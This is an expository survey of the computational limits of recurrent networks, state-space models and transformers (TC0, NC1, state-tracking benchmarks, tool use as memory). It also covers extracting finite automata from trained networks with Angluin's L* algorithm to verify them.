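- PNC1: circuits of depth proportional to $\log n$ whose gates add, subtract and multiply whole numbers of any size, and which accept if the final number is positive;
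- L: problems that a Turing machine can solve with working memory proportional to $\log n$;
- P: problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

Each class contains the one before it, but nobody has proved that any of these containments is strict. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that even TC0 = P remains possible. AC0, the class of constant-depth circuits without majority gates, provably cannot compute majority or parity.

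### Composing permutations of five objects

The word problem for $S_5$ is to find the combined effect of a sequence of permutations of five objects. A finite automaton with 120 states, one for each permutation, can solve it. A circuit can also solve it by representing each permutation as a small table and repeatedly composing neighbouring tables in pairs. Each round has constant depth, and a sequence of $n$ permutations takes $\log_2 n$ rounds, so the problem is in NC1. The same method works for the transition tables of any finite automaton, so every regular language is in NC1.

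David Barrington proved in the 1980s that no problem in NC1 is harder than composing a sequence of permutations of five objects. His proof turns a circuit of depth proportional to $\log n$ into a product of permutations. Let $\sigma$ send $1 \to 2 \to 3 \to 4 \to 5 \to 1$, and let $\tau$ send $1 \to 3 \to 5 \to 4 \to 2 \to 1$. Applying $\sigma$, then $\tau$, then undoing $\sigma$, then undoing $\tau$ gives $1 \to 3 \to 2 \to 5 \to 4 \to 1$, which is another cycle through all five objects. Suppose that $\sigma$ and its inverse appear in the product only if condition A holds, and $\tau$ and its inverse only if B holds. If either condition fails, the remaining moves cancel. The product is a cycle exactly when both conditions hold, so it computes A AND B.

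The result is again a cycle of five objects, so it can serve as $\sigma$ or $\tau$ in the next gate. Each level of the circuit makes the product about four times as long. Ten levels give about a million permutations, and a depth proportional to $\log n$ gives a product whose length is polynomial in $n$. In an Abelian group the four moves always cancel, so the method fails at the first level. For permutations of four objects it fails after a few levels, for the same reason that three diagonal layers are enough to track them.

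The word problem for $S_5$ is therefore NC1-complete, meaning that constant-depth circuits for it would yield constant-depth circuits for everything in NC1. Theorists use it to represent state tracking because tracking the values of five variables as a program repeatedly swaps them is the same problem. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) places it at the highest of four levels. At the first level, a program sets each variable only once. At the second, it can overwrite a variable with a new constant. At the third, it can also update a variable from its own old value, as in $x = x + 5$ modulo some number. At the fourth, it can copy or swap variables. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the regular languages in TC0 are exactly those of the first three levels.

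It is less clear how often ordinary programs need the fourth level. The researchers examined short Python functions and counted the steps at which changing a variable could affect the final output. Many functions had a very high count, which they take as a sign that periodic state tracking, found on the third and fourth levels, matters for real code. But parity, which needs only increments, also has a high count, so this measure can't distinguish programs like it from those that need swaps.

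### Why early state-space models lie in TC0

William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal applied these classes to state-space models in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024). For a diagonal network such as Mamba, each coordinate follows $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$. Starting from zero, its value after $n$ symbols is

$$h_n = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (a_{j+1}\,a_{j+2} \cdots a_n)\, b_j.$$

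The numbers $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the input to the layer but not on the layer's own state, so a circuit can compute all of them at once. It then has to compute products and sums of at most $n$ numbers, and TC0 circuits can do both in constant depth. A stack with a fixed number of layers therefore also has constant depth. The same holds for older state-space models that apply one fixed matrix at every step, because the product of the matrices over many steps is a power of that matrix.

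This argument does not apply if the matrices are full and depend on the input, because the long product can then be a product of arbitrary permutation matrices, which is the $S_5$ problem. Diagonal state-space models, by contrast, cannot solve the $S_5$ problem at every length unless TC0 equals NC1. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that transformers whose precision grows like $\log n$ are also in TC0, so on this measure Mamba's recurrent form gives it no advantage over a transformer.

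A network in TC0 can't necessarily solve every problem in TC0. Parity is in the class, but Mamba's non-negative coefficients prevent it from computing parity at fixed precision. The circuit bound therefore doesn't rule out everything a diagonal network can't do. It also depends on a conjecture, unlike the theorem of Shakerinava and colleagues. But the circuit approach also covers networks for which there is no such exact theorem.

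### From permutation matrices to nonlinear updates

Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, extended the classification to more powerful networks.

The weakest linear networks that can track $S_5$ are permutation-diagonal. Their matrices have the form $A = PD$, where $D$ scales the coordinates and $P$, which has a single 1 in each column, moves them. The product of two such matrices has the same form, so a circuit can combine the moves as it would the transition tables of an automaton and multiply the scaling factors separately. Both steps are in NC1, and since these networks can also simulate any finite automaton, they are NC1-complete.

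DeltaNet and RWKV-7 are linear recurrent networks that multiply their state by a diagonal matrix minus the product of a column vector and a row vector. They can multiply a sequence of $3 \times 3$ matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1 and decide whether the top-left entry of the product is positive, which is a complete problem for PNC1. No linear recurrent network can solve problems outside PNC1, because multiplying two matrices of fixed size takes a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so multiplying $n$ of them pairwise in a tree takes an arithmetic circuit of depth proportional to $\log n$.

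The proof for DeltaNet uses a four-layer network. A single DeltaNet update changes the state in only one direction, so the network needs up to 694 updates to apply an arbitrary matrix to the nine numbers it tracks. It reads the input in blocks of 78 matrices, or 702 tokens, and applies the product of one block while reading the next. The third layer decides which update to apply by looking up the last 1,404 tokens in a table with about $10^{670}$ entries. The table's size doesn't grow with the input's length, so the theorem holds, but nobody could build the network as described.

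Nonlinear networks can go further still. Consider a graph whose nodes are numbered, with at most one edge leaving each node, always to a higher number, and with the edges listed in order of their starting nodes. The problem is to say whether a path leads from a node $s$ to a node $t$. It is L-complete, and a nonlinear network can solve it by counting. Each node number appears as that many repeated symbols, and a counter $S$ holds the last node reached. For each edge from $i$ to $j$, the network subtracts $i$ from $S$. If the result is 0, the edge starts at the current node, and the network sets $S$ to $j$. Otherwise it restores the old value with the help of a second counter. Starting from node 1 with target 5:

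| Edge read | $S$ before | $S - i$ | $S$ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 → 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 → 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

The network ends at 5, so it accepts. Its response to $j$ depends on its state, whereas in a linear layer the input alone determines the update. This difference explains the result only informally. The claim that a stack of linear layers cannot solve the problem rests on the conjecture that circuits of nearly logarithmic depth cannot solve every problem in L.

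A nonlinear network with precision proportional to $\log n$ can solve only problems in L, because a Turing machine can simulate it in logarithmic space by storing its current state. With polynomial precision, the network can store an entire stack in a single number, as in Siegelmann and Sontag's construction. It can then solve a P-complete problem, one of the hardest in P, if each input is followed by enough blank symbols to give it time to compute. The table gives the results, with depth measured in two-input gates and constant factors omitted.

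| Network | Class | Circuit depth |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, transformer | Within TC0 | $\log n$ |
| Permutation-diagonal | NC1-complete | $\log n$ |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | PNC1-complete | $\log n \log^* n$ |
| Nonlinear, logarithmic precision | L-complete | $\log^2 n$ |
| Nonlinear, polynomial precision | P-complete | No fixed power of $\log n$, if P is larger than NC |

(NC is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve in depth $\log^k n$ for some fixed $k$.)

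The differences above NC1 depend entirely on precision that grows with the input. At fixed size and precision, every recurrent network in the table is a finite automaton, and NC1 contains every language that finite automata recognize. Logarithmic precision is fairly realistic, but the matrix problem needs much more, because the product's entries can triple with each matrix. A 32-bit floating-point number can reliably hold these entries exactly for only up to 16 matrices.

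### The price in parallel speed

For inputs of 64,000 to 1 million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 16 to 20 and its square is about 256 to 400. Merrill and colleagues conclude that a nonlinear network with logarithmic precision probably takes 16 to 20 times as long as a transformer on ideal parallel hardware. They treat logarithmic depth as the limit of efficient parallel computation.

DeltaNet has a much smaller overhead. Its extra factor, $\log^* n$, is the number of times the logarithm must be applied to $n$ to bring it to at most 1. Merrill and colleagues put it at 3 for these lengths, which is right for natural logarithms, but it is 4 or 5 for the base-2 logarithms that give the figures of 16 to 20. All these figures leave out constant factors, so they are better evidence of how the overhead grows than of actual running times.

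The circuit that reduces a million sequential steps to a depth of 400 is impractical. With logarithmic precision, the network has only polynomially many possible states, so a circuit can list what each symbol does to every state and merge these lists in pairs. But two counters that can each reach a million have $10^{12}$ combined states, and every list would need an entry for each of them. A more practical method replaces the nonlinear update with a series of linear approximations, each of which a parallel scan can solve. Merrill and colleagues cite work showing that this takes time proportional to $\log^2 n$ for networks with predictable dynamics, which matches the theory.

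### Graphs and matrices in training

Merrill and colleagues then trained two-layer networks on both problems, using 70,000 examples with up to 100 nodes or matrices. They tested the networks on examples of size 1 to 100, 101 to 200 and 201 to 300.

| Task | Nonlinear network | DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph connectivity | Nearly perfect at all sizes | High up to 100, then much worse | High up to 100, then much worse | High up to 100, then much worse |
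| Matrix products modulo a prime | Nearly perfect up to 100, then somewhat worse | Nearly perfect up to 100, then somewhat worse | Poor at all sizes | Poor at all sizes |
| Matrix products in whole numbers | Perfect or nearly so at all sizes | Perfect or nearly so at all sizes | Clearly worse, but better on longer inputs | Much worse beyond 100 |

The researchers conclude that the theory predicts what the networks learn. The ranking fits, but the graph experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because its graphs are a very special kind. They put each of the nodes $0, 1, \ldots, n$ into one of two groups and drew an edge from each node to the next one in its group. Node 0 then reaches node $n$ exactly when both are in the same group, which means the group changes an even number of times between them. The group changes between $i$ and $i+1$ exactly when there is no edge from $i$ to $i+1$,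 so the task reduces to computing the parity of the number of these missing edges.

Parity is in TC0, far below the limit on linear networks, so that limit cannot explain why DeltaNet and RWKV-7 failed on longer graphs. They may have failed because they had difficulty learning parity. A fairer test would use graphs in which many paths merge, so that a network has to track which node it has reached.

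The matrix tasks also differ from the one in the theorem because they use arithmetic modulo a fixed prime, which allows only finitely many matrices. A finite automaton can therefore do them, though they are still NC1-complete. Even modulo 2, the 168 invertible $3 \times 3$ matrices form a group that no number of diagonal layers can track. The failures of Mamba and the transformer are therefore consistent with the bound, although the bound does not predict failure on short sequences.

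In the whole-number version, the networks had to determine whether the top-left entry of the product was 0. With 300 matrices, an entry can have more than 140 digits, so the networks probably did not compute it exactly. There may be a shortcut, because once the top row of the product is all zeros, it stays that way, and a network can detect this without knowing the entries of other products. If such shortcuts become more useful as inputs get longer, they could explain Mamba's better results on longer inputs.

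### A benchmark with 64,000 assignments

StateBench, the benchmark that accompanies the hierarchy, is based on the four levels of assignment. The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on programs with 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on programs with up to 64,000. They tried Gated DeltaNet, which adds to DeltaNet a factor that can shrink the whole state, with and without negative eigenvalues.

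| Level | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | Does not generalise reliably | Perfect | Perfect |
| Overwrite with a constant | Does not generalise reliably | Perfect | Perfect |
| Update from own value | Does not generalise reliably | Perfect | Perfect |
| Swap variables | Not fully learned even at training lengths | Fails just beyond training lengths | Works up to about 10 times the training length |

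The last row only partly fits the theory. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can represent every finite automaton at fixed precision, so a correct solution exists for 64,000 swaps, but training did not find one. On the matrix task modulo a prime, Merrill and colleagues' DeltaNet also did well at training lengths but got worse on longer sequences.

The third row is more surprising, because a linear network without negative eigenvalues provably cannot compute parity in exact arithmetic. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* constructs a Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues that uses rounding to recognise strings with an even number of a's. It is unknown whether the trained networks use rounding in the same way.

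General-purpose language models did worse than the small specialised ones. On swaps, the open models were no better than chance at any length, even on programs with only eight assignments. Four commercial models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) did well on the first two levels, but their accuracy on the other two dropped to near zero as inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

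### Short inputs and single passes

A circuit bound cannot explain why a network fails on eight assignments. For any fixed maximum length, a constant-depth circuit can solve the $S_5$ problem by listing every case. The bound rules out a single network that is correct at every length but, unlike the counting argument for MAJORITY, it does not give a length at which errors must begin. Composing a million permutations in pairs takes only 20 rounds, so a transformer with several dozen layers might be deep enough for every input people give it in practice.

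The bounds also apply to a single pass, in which the network reads the input once and answers immediately. Language models usually write intermediate steps first, each of which becomes input to the next. How much this helps a transformer depends on the number of steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer with logarithmic precision stays in TC0 if the number of steps is proportional to $\log n$. With polynomially many steps, transformers with a simplified form of attention can solve exactly the problems in P. To follow a series of swaps, for instance, a transformer can write down the current arrangement after each one. Each step is then easy because the model only has to find the next swap and apply it to the last arrangement.

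Recurrent networks gain much less than transformers from writing. A transformer can attend to the input and everything it has written, so its memory grows with the text. A recurrent network carries forward only its hidden state, so when it starts writing, after reading all the swaps, it can use only what that state has retained. At fixed size and precision, it therefore still recognises only regular languages, however much it writes, and the limit on diagonal networks for $S_5$ seems to hold as well. Writing would help if the network could write the new arrangement after each swap, before reading the next.

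*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) proves a limit of this kind without relying on an unproven conjecture. The network reads a string of $n$ bits and then a position $j$, and must output the XOR of bit $j$ with the parity of the whole string. Because $j$ comes after the string, the network's state at the end of the string must determine the answers for all $n$ positions. At least $2^{n-1}$ different lists of answers are possible, so a pure Gated DeltaNet needs at least $n - 1$ bits of state, even with a scratchpad of unlimited length. But a single $128 \times 128$ state in 16-bit numbers has 262,144 bits, so the theorem permits success on quite long strings.

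### Tools as external memory

A tool can supply the memory that a recurrent network lacks. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) studies models with fixed memory on tasks where the number of likely answers grows without limit, such as adding ever longer numbers. A model with $B$ bits of state can give at most $2^B$ different answers if its output depends only on that state. It must therefore fail on large enough problems, no matter how many intermediate steps it writes out first. A single use of a tool doesn't help either, because the model still has to compress the tool's reply into its state before it answers.

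The limit disappears if the model can use the tool repeatedly. Malach and colleagues use a memory tool with a pointer that the model moves left or right to read and write symbols. The tool acts as a Turing machine's tape, so the model only has to look up the action for each combination of state and symbol. They prove that a simple learning algorithm can learn any computable task of this kind and perform it accurately at every sufficiently large size, if its training data contain the right sequence of tool calls. The proof is about memory, but the same construction also removes the TC0 bound, because a polynomial number of tool calls can carry out any computation in P.

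In the experiments, models were trained to imitate the steps of long addition on numbers of at most five digits. With the tool, Mamba and the LSTM added numbers of 1,000 digits perfectly, while the transformers failed on longer numbers. The other arithmetic and reasoning tasks used training problems of size 10, except the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which used 8 disks. The table gives the largest size at which accuracy was above 5%, and the accuracy at that size.

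| Task | Mamba | LSTM | Pythia (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication by a one-digit number | 1,000 (100%) | 500 (100%) | 20 (79%) |
| Multiplication by a two-digit number | 1,000 (100%) | 100 (100%) | 14 (12%) |
| Evaluating a graph of logical operations | 1,000 (98%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (5%) |
| Tower of Hanoi | 12 (49%) | 8 (100%) | 8 (100%) |

Without the tool, or with only one tool call, training on addition produced little or no generalisation to longer numbers. The memory limit does not explain this, since a million-bit state can represent any 300,000-digit answer. The traces probably helped because they break the task into steps that are the same at every length. They also contain the whole algorithm, so the models did not have to discover it. The networks of Papazov and colleagues similarly learned from an expert's traces.

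The trade-off between expressiveness and speed remains despite these results. Each tool call depends on the reply to the previous one, so the model has to make the calls in order. A linear network that uses tools therefore does the sequential work while generating its answer that it avoids within a single pass. The results do limit what a circuit bound can guarantee about a deployed system. A proof that Mamba cannot track $S_5$ in one pass does not show that an agent built on Mamba cannot do so with a memory tool.

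## Extracting a finite automaton from a trained network

Limits on what an architecture can represent apply to every network of that type, so we can learn little from them about any particular one. To find out what a trained network does, researchers try to extract a finite automaton that gives the same answers. A person can read an automaton with a few states, and a model checker, a program that compares a system with a formal specification, can examine the automaton's behaviour on strings of every length.

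Suppose the specification is an automaton $A$ that accepts the strings the network is allowed to accept. The checker runs the extracted automaton $H$ alongside $A$ and looks for a reachable pair of states in which $H$ accepts and $A$ rejects. If $H$ has 100 states and $A$ has 10, there are at most 1,000 pairs to check. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) compares the goal of extraction to a compiler that turns the program in a network's weights into symbols that ordinary checking tools can process.

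An extracted automaton is useful only if it matches the network. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes an automaton's accuracy, its agreement with the correct answers, from its fidelity, its agreement with the network. An automaton with perfect accuracy but poor fidelity gives correct answers where the network makes mistakes, so examining the automaton would not reveal them.

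Older extraction methods record the hidden states that occur while the network reads strings, group them with a clustering algorithm, and treat each group as one state of the automaton. The user has to choose the number of groups in advance, and choosing too few merges states that behave differently. Angluin's L* algorithm instead determines the number of states as it runs.

### Angluin's algorithm

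Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns an unknown language from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a string is in the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton recognises exactly that language and, if not, returns a counterexample, a string on which the two differ. We can answer any membership query about a trained network by running it on the string, so the hardness of learning automata from random examples is not an obstacle here.

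The algorithm relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Call two strings equivalent if, whatever we append to both, the results are either both in the language or both outside it. A language is regular exactly when its strings fall into finitely many such classes, and the classes are the states of its smallest automaton. Since L* can't try every possible continuation, it keeps a short list of test suffixes and an observation table. The table has a row for each string under consideration and a column for each suffix, and an entry is 1 if the string followed by the suffix is in the language. Strings with different rows must lead to different states. The algorithm then goes as follows:

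1. Start with the empty string ε as the only state and the only suffix.
2. Fill in the rows for each state's string and for each of its one-symbol extensions.
3. If the row of some extension matches no existing state, make that extension a new state and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise every transition has a destination, so propose the resulting automaton in an equivalence query.
5. If a counterexample comes back, use it to find a suffix that separates two strings the table had treated as equivalent, add that suffix as a column, and go back to step 2.

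Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a suitable network for trying this out. It has one recurrent layer of 100 ReLU units, and they trained it on the parity of every binary string of up to ten symbols. Many other functions fit those data equally well, but the network's error stayed at zero on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. On this network, L* would produce the following table:

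| String | Followed by ε | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | Starting state |
| 0 | 0 | Same row as ε |
| 1 | 1 | New state |
| 10 | 1 | Same row as 1 |
| 11 | 0 | Same row as ε |

After five membership queries, the proposal is the two-state parity automaton.

Van Rossem and Saxe extracted their automaton differently, by merging strings that led the network to the same hidden vector. This automaton had far more than two states, because training had left several vectors for each parity, but a standard minimisation algorithm reduced it to two. L* only builds minimal automata, so it would not have shown this redundancy. Van Rossem and Saxe also found that with too little data or larger initial weights, the network fitted all its training strings but did no better than chance on strings of 100 symbols.

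L* would make the same first proposal for any network that is right about those five strings. Suppose a faulty network is right about strings with at most two 1s and rejects all others. The equivalence query might return 111, which the parity automaton accepts and the network rejects. The automaton treats 11 and ε as equivalent, but appending a 1 to each separates them, since the network accepts 1 and rejects 111. The suffix 1 therefore becomes a second column:

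| String | Followed by ε | Followed by 1 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 1 | Starting state |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Same row as ε |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Second state |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | Same row as 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | New state |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | Same row as 11 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | Same row as 11 |

The new automaton has three states and accepts the strings with exactly one 1, which is what this network does.

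*Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) states that, if all the answers are right, L* finds the smallest automaton in time polynomial in its size and the total length of the counterexamples. For a neural network, the equivalence query is hard to answer. Running the network on finitely many strings cannot settle it, and the exact question is undecidable for recurrent networks in general.

### Comparing the automaton with the hidden states

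In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) answer the equivalence query approximately by building a second automaton from the network's hidden states. They divide the space of hidden vectors into regions and treat each region as a state. Starting from the network's initial vector, they try every symbol and record which region the network enters next, using the first vector that reaches a region to represent the whole region. At the same time, they run the automaton that L* proposed on the same symbols and record which of its states corresponds to each region.

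If the network and the proposed automaton classify a string differently during the comparison, that string is a counterexample for L*. A single region may also end up paired with two different states of the proposed automaton. Because that automaton is minimal, some suffix $s$ is accepted from one state and rejected from the other. The method takes the strings $w_1$ and $w_2$ that led to this conflict and runs the network on $w_1s$ and $w_2s$. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either, that string is a counterexample for L*. If it agrees on both, the network distinguishes $w_1$ from $w_2$, so the region is too coarse and the method splits it.

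On the two-unit parity network, for example, the method starts with all hidden vectors in one region. The empty string ε pairs that region with Even, and the string 1 pairs it with Odd, which is a conflict. The network rejects ε and accepts 1, as the parity automaton does, so the region has to be split. A boundary halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 0) leaves (1, 1) on the same side as (1, 0). The string 11 then causes another conflict, and a second split puts (1, 1) in its own region. Two regions now correspond to Even and one to Odd. No conflicts remain, so the method accepts the automaton.

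In practice, Weiss and colleagues make the first split much finer, along the ten coordinates where the conflicting vectors differ most, because the method would otherwise accept very small, wrong automata. Each later split adds just one region, using a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary as far as possible from the points on either side. Every counterexample is genuine because the network has processed it. However, agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network.

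### Results on small languages

All the networks in these experiments were two-layer GRUs or LSTMs. The Tomita grammars are seven regular languages of 0s and 1s that researchers have long used as a benchmark. Each row for the random languages covers three networks.

| Target language | Units per layer | Time | Extracted automaton | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita grammars, up to 5 states | GRU, 100 | Under 2 s each | Correct for all seven | Not given |
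| Random, 10 states, 3 letters | GRU, 50 | Stopped at 30 s | 11, 11 and 155 states | At least 99.8% |
| Random, 10 states, 3 letters | GRU, 100 | 11 s on average | 11, 10 and 11 states | At least 99.9% |
| Random, 10 states, 3 letters | GRU, 500 | Stopped at 30 s | 10 states each | At least 99.9% |
| Balanced brackets among letters | GRU, 50 | Stopped at 400 s | Correct to depth 8 | 99.98% of training strings |
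| Balanced brackets among letters | LSTM, 50 | Stopped at 400 s | Correct to depth 8 | 99.98% of training strings |

The agreement for the random languages held on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. An older method, which splits the range of every hidden-state coordinate in half, could not finish within 1,000 seconds on the same networks. The partial automata it produced often had more than 60,000 states.

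In a larger set of 54 runs on random languages, 36 ended with an automaton for exactly the language the network had been trained on. One run stopped far too early, which the method cannot rule out, and accepted a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language.

For the bracket networks, Weiss and colleagues also tried answering equivalence queries with random strings. L* then reached only depth 2 for the GRU and depth 3 for the LSTM. The alphabet had 26 letters and two brackets, so fewer than one in 40,000 random ten-symbol strings contains the six brackets needed for depth 3.

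### Errors behind perfect scores

Extraction also exposed mistakes in networks that had looked flawless. Each of the following was 100% accurate on 20,000 or more training strings and on 2,000 test strings:

| Task | Network | A string it wrongly accepted | Time to find an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | LSTM | `5x.nem` | About 5 s |
| The digits 1 to 5 in order, among letters | LSTM | `aca11` | About 95 s |
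| Lists in a simplified JSON format | GRU | `[[,]` | About 11 s |

The GRU for balanced brackets, which had been perfect on about 44,700 training strings, also accepted an unbalanced string.

These errors are consistent with the test scores. A perfect result on 2,000 random test strings gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.15% on strings of the same kind. The negative examples for email addresses and brackets were correct strings with a few random edits, so the tests included few other kinds of strings that the networks should reject. L* instead chooses strings based on the network's previous outputs.

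On the three tasks in the table, the method found errors easily but did not produce a readable model. After 400 seconds, the JSON network's automaton had 441 states and the digit network's had 118, although both agreed almost perfectly with their networks. The email network's last automaton had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues argue that the size of these automata reflects the complexity of the networks, since L* adds a state only when concrete strings require it. If so, no small automaton could represent these networks faithfully.

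### What random testing guarantees

Random testing is weaker at finding rare errors, but it has a guarantee that the comparison of hidden states lacks. Suppose the proposed automaton disagrees with the network on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of strings drawn from some distribution. By the same calculation as for PAC learning, the chance that $n$ random strings all miss the disagreement is at most $e^{-\epsilon n}$. L* may make many equivalence queries, so the chance of a mistake has to stay small over all of them together. Allowing a chance of $\delta/2^i$ on the $i$th query keeps the total below $\delta$, and this takes

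$$n_i = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$$

samples. With $\epsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the first query needs 530 strings and the tenth needs 1,154. If the procedure stops, then with at least 99% probability the automaton agrees with the network on at least 99% of the distribution.

The assurance applies only to strings drawn from that distribution. A common way to draw strings is to stop with a fixed probability after each symbol. If that probability is 0.1, the average length is 9, and only about one string in 38,000 has 100 symbols or more. A network that computes parity correctly up to 99 symbols and is wrong on every longer string would pass the first test 98.6% of the time.

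### Checking one property during learning

Checking a network often doesn't require the whole automaton. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) points out that we can't always define correctness completely; if we could write down exactly which pictures show a dog, we probably wouldn't need a network to recognise them. More limited requirements are easier to state. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) gives the example that every opening tag in an XML document must have a matching closing tag somewhere after it. A finite automaton can check this for a fixed set of tags, even though valid XML as a whole is not a regular language.

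Their method checks such a property $A$ every time L* proposes an automaton $H$:

1. If $H$ accepts some string that $A$ forbids, run the network on that string. If the network accepts it too, the network violates the property and the search is over. Otherwise the string is a counterexample for L*.
2. If $H$ accepts nothing that $A$ forbids, test random strings to see whether the network accepts any that $H$ rejects. If one turns up, it goes to L* as a counterexample. If none does, the property passes.

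A reported violation is certain, but a pass is only statistical evidence that the network accepts few forbidden strings. After a pass, $H$ rejects any forbidden string that the network accepts, and the random test has shown that such disagreements between $H$ and the network are probably rare.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained 30 LSTMs on random automata with up to 30 states and checked them against 138 specifications. They set $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ to 0.0005 and limited each check to ten minutes.

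| Method | Average time | Violations found | Average length of violation | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing alone | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract an automaton, then check it | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Check while learning | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

The property-directed method, which checks while learning, was the fastest, and the violations it found were ten times shorter than those from random testing. But random testing found more violations, including at least 13 in cases where the property-directed method found none. These networks only had to be 95% accurate on their training data, so violations were probably common, which favours random testing.

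A short violation can also reveal a general pattern. In one network the string *abcee* was a violation, and *abce* was a loop in the extracted automaton. The researchers repeated the loop up to 100 times, and every resulting string was also a violation. They found such patterns, which they call faulty flows, for 81 of the 109 violations.

They also trained seven networks to recognise chains of contacts between people, using records of who met whom in hospitals, schools and other places. The networks were about 99% accurate on test data. The property to check was that any two neighbours in a chain had met at some time. Checking while learning found a violation in every network, in 0.4 seconds on average. Each violation was a chain of two people who had never met, which is shorter than any training chain, since those had lengths between 5 and 15. The final automata had only two states, enough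 to find the errors but hardly enough to describe what the networks had learned.

### Networks that count

At fixed precision, every recurrent network is equivalent to some finite automaton, so given perfect answers to its queries, L* would eventually find that automaton. But the GRU for balanced brackets carries 100 numbers from one step to the next, and at 32 bits each it could have up to $2^{3200}$ states. With that many states, a running time polynomial in the number of states doesn't guarantee that L* will finish in a practical amount of time.

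The number of states the automaton needs depends on what the network computes. Parity needs two states for strings of any length. An automaton that recognises $a^n b^n$ for $n$ up to $N$ needs $2N + 2$ states, so matching the LSTM that was correct up to $n = 256$ takes at least 514. Balanced brackets up to depth $D$ need $D + 2$ states. In the extraction experiments, each new counterexample typically let L* add one more level of nesting, so by depth 8 the automaton had about ten states and was still wrong about every deeper string that the network handled correctly. Yet it agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings, which went up to depth 11, so a test on similar strings would hardly reveal that the automaton had a depth limit.

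An extracted automaton can also be more correct than its network. One of the networks that Pert and colleagues trained was perfect until length 300 and then fell to chance. If the test strings stop with probability 0.1 after each symbol, the chance of drawing one that long is about 2 in $10^{14}$, so extraction would miss the failure and return a clean automaton for the intended task. A model checker could then validly prove that the automaton has some property at every length, even though the network would not have it.

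An obvious way to handle counting is to extract a model with more memory. Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, extract visibly pushdown grammars, which describe languages with nesting in which each symbol determines whether a stack grows or shrinks. Two grammar rules describe balanced brackets at every depth. The method uses random sampling for the equivalence queries. Because it needs only the network's yes-or-no answers, it also works on transformers.

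It extracted exactly the right grammar from a transformer trained on balanced brackets. But the learning method da Silva and Yovine started from submits only balanced strings to the network and records every other string as rejected without checking. When they did check, the transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001 unbalanced inputs. The learner chose these inputs and may have repeated some, so the figure does not estimate the transformer's overall error rate, but the transformer had clearly not learned the language. With only two kinds of symbol, the balanced strings are the entire language, so the original method would extract the same correct grammar from a network that accepted everything. Choosing a richer type of model had brought in the assumption that the network rejects unbalanced strings, which was false here.

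### Larger alphabets and language models

The observation table needs a row for every combination of a state and a symbol. The largest alphabet in the 2018 experiments had 38 symbols. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the table for a 100-state automaton would need ten million rows, with a separate query for each row and suffix. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) presents an algorithm for very large or even infinite alphabets, which learns from recorded runs of the network instead of choosing its own queries. But the paper's first comparison with earlier methods uses the Tomita grammars, which have two symbols and at most five states.

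L* also requires consistent answers, because one wrong entry in the table can create a state that doesn't exist. *CEDAR* (2026) uses a language model to answer membership queries about a task for an embodied agent. It handles errors by reconciling conflicting answers and by running each proposed automaton in the agent's environment to find counterexamples. The automaton it learns describes the task and can be right where the language model was wrong, so it isn't a faithful model of the language model. The extraction results described here, including the one from 2026, are for small networks trained on artificial languages, so they don't show that the method works on a general-purpose language model.

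## What no algorithm can decide about recurrent networks

Angluin's algorithm requires a test of whether an automaton and a network agree on every string. If the network's numbers can have unlimited precision, this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every network. Several other questions that people might ask before trusting a network are undecidable too, and most of the proofs start from the halting problem.

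### From halting to networks

The halting problem is to decide, given a program and its input, whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing's 1936 work showed that no algorithm solves it. If one did, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses the algorithm to decide whether P would stop when given its own text. D then loops forever if P would stop, and stops if P would not. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible.

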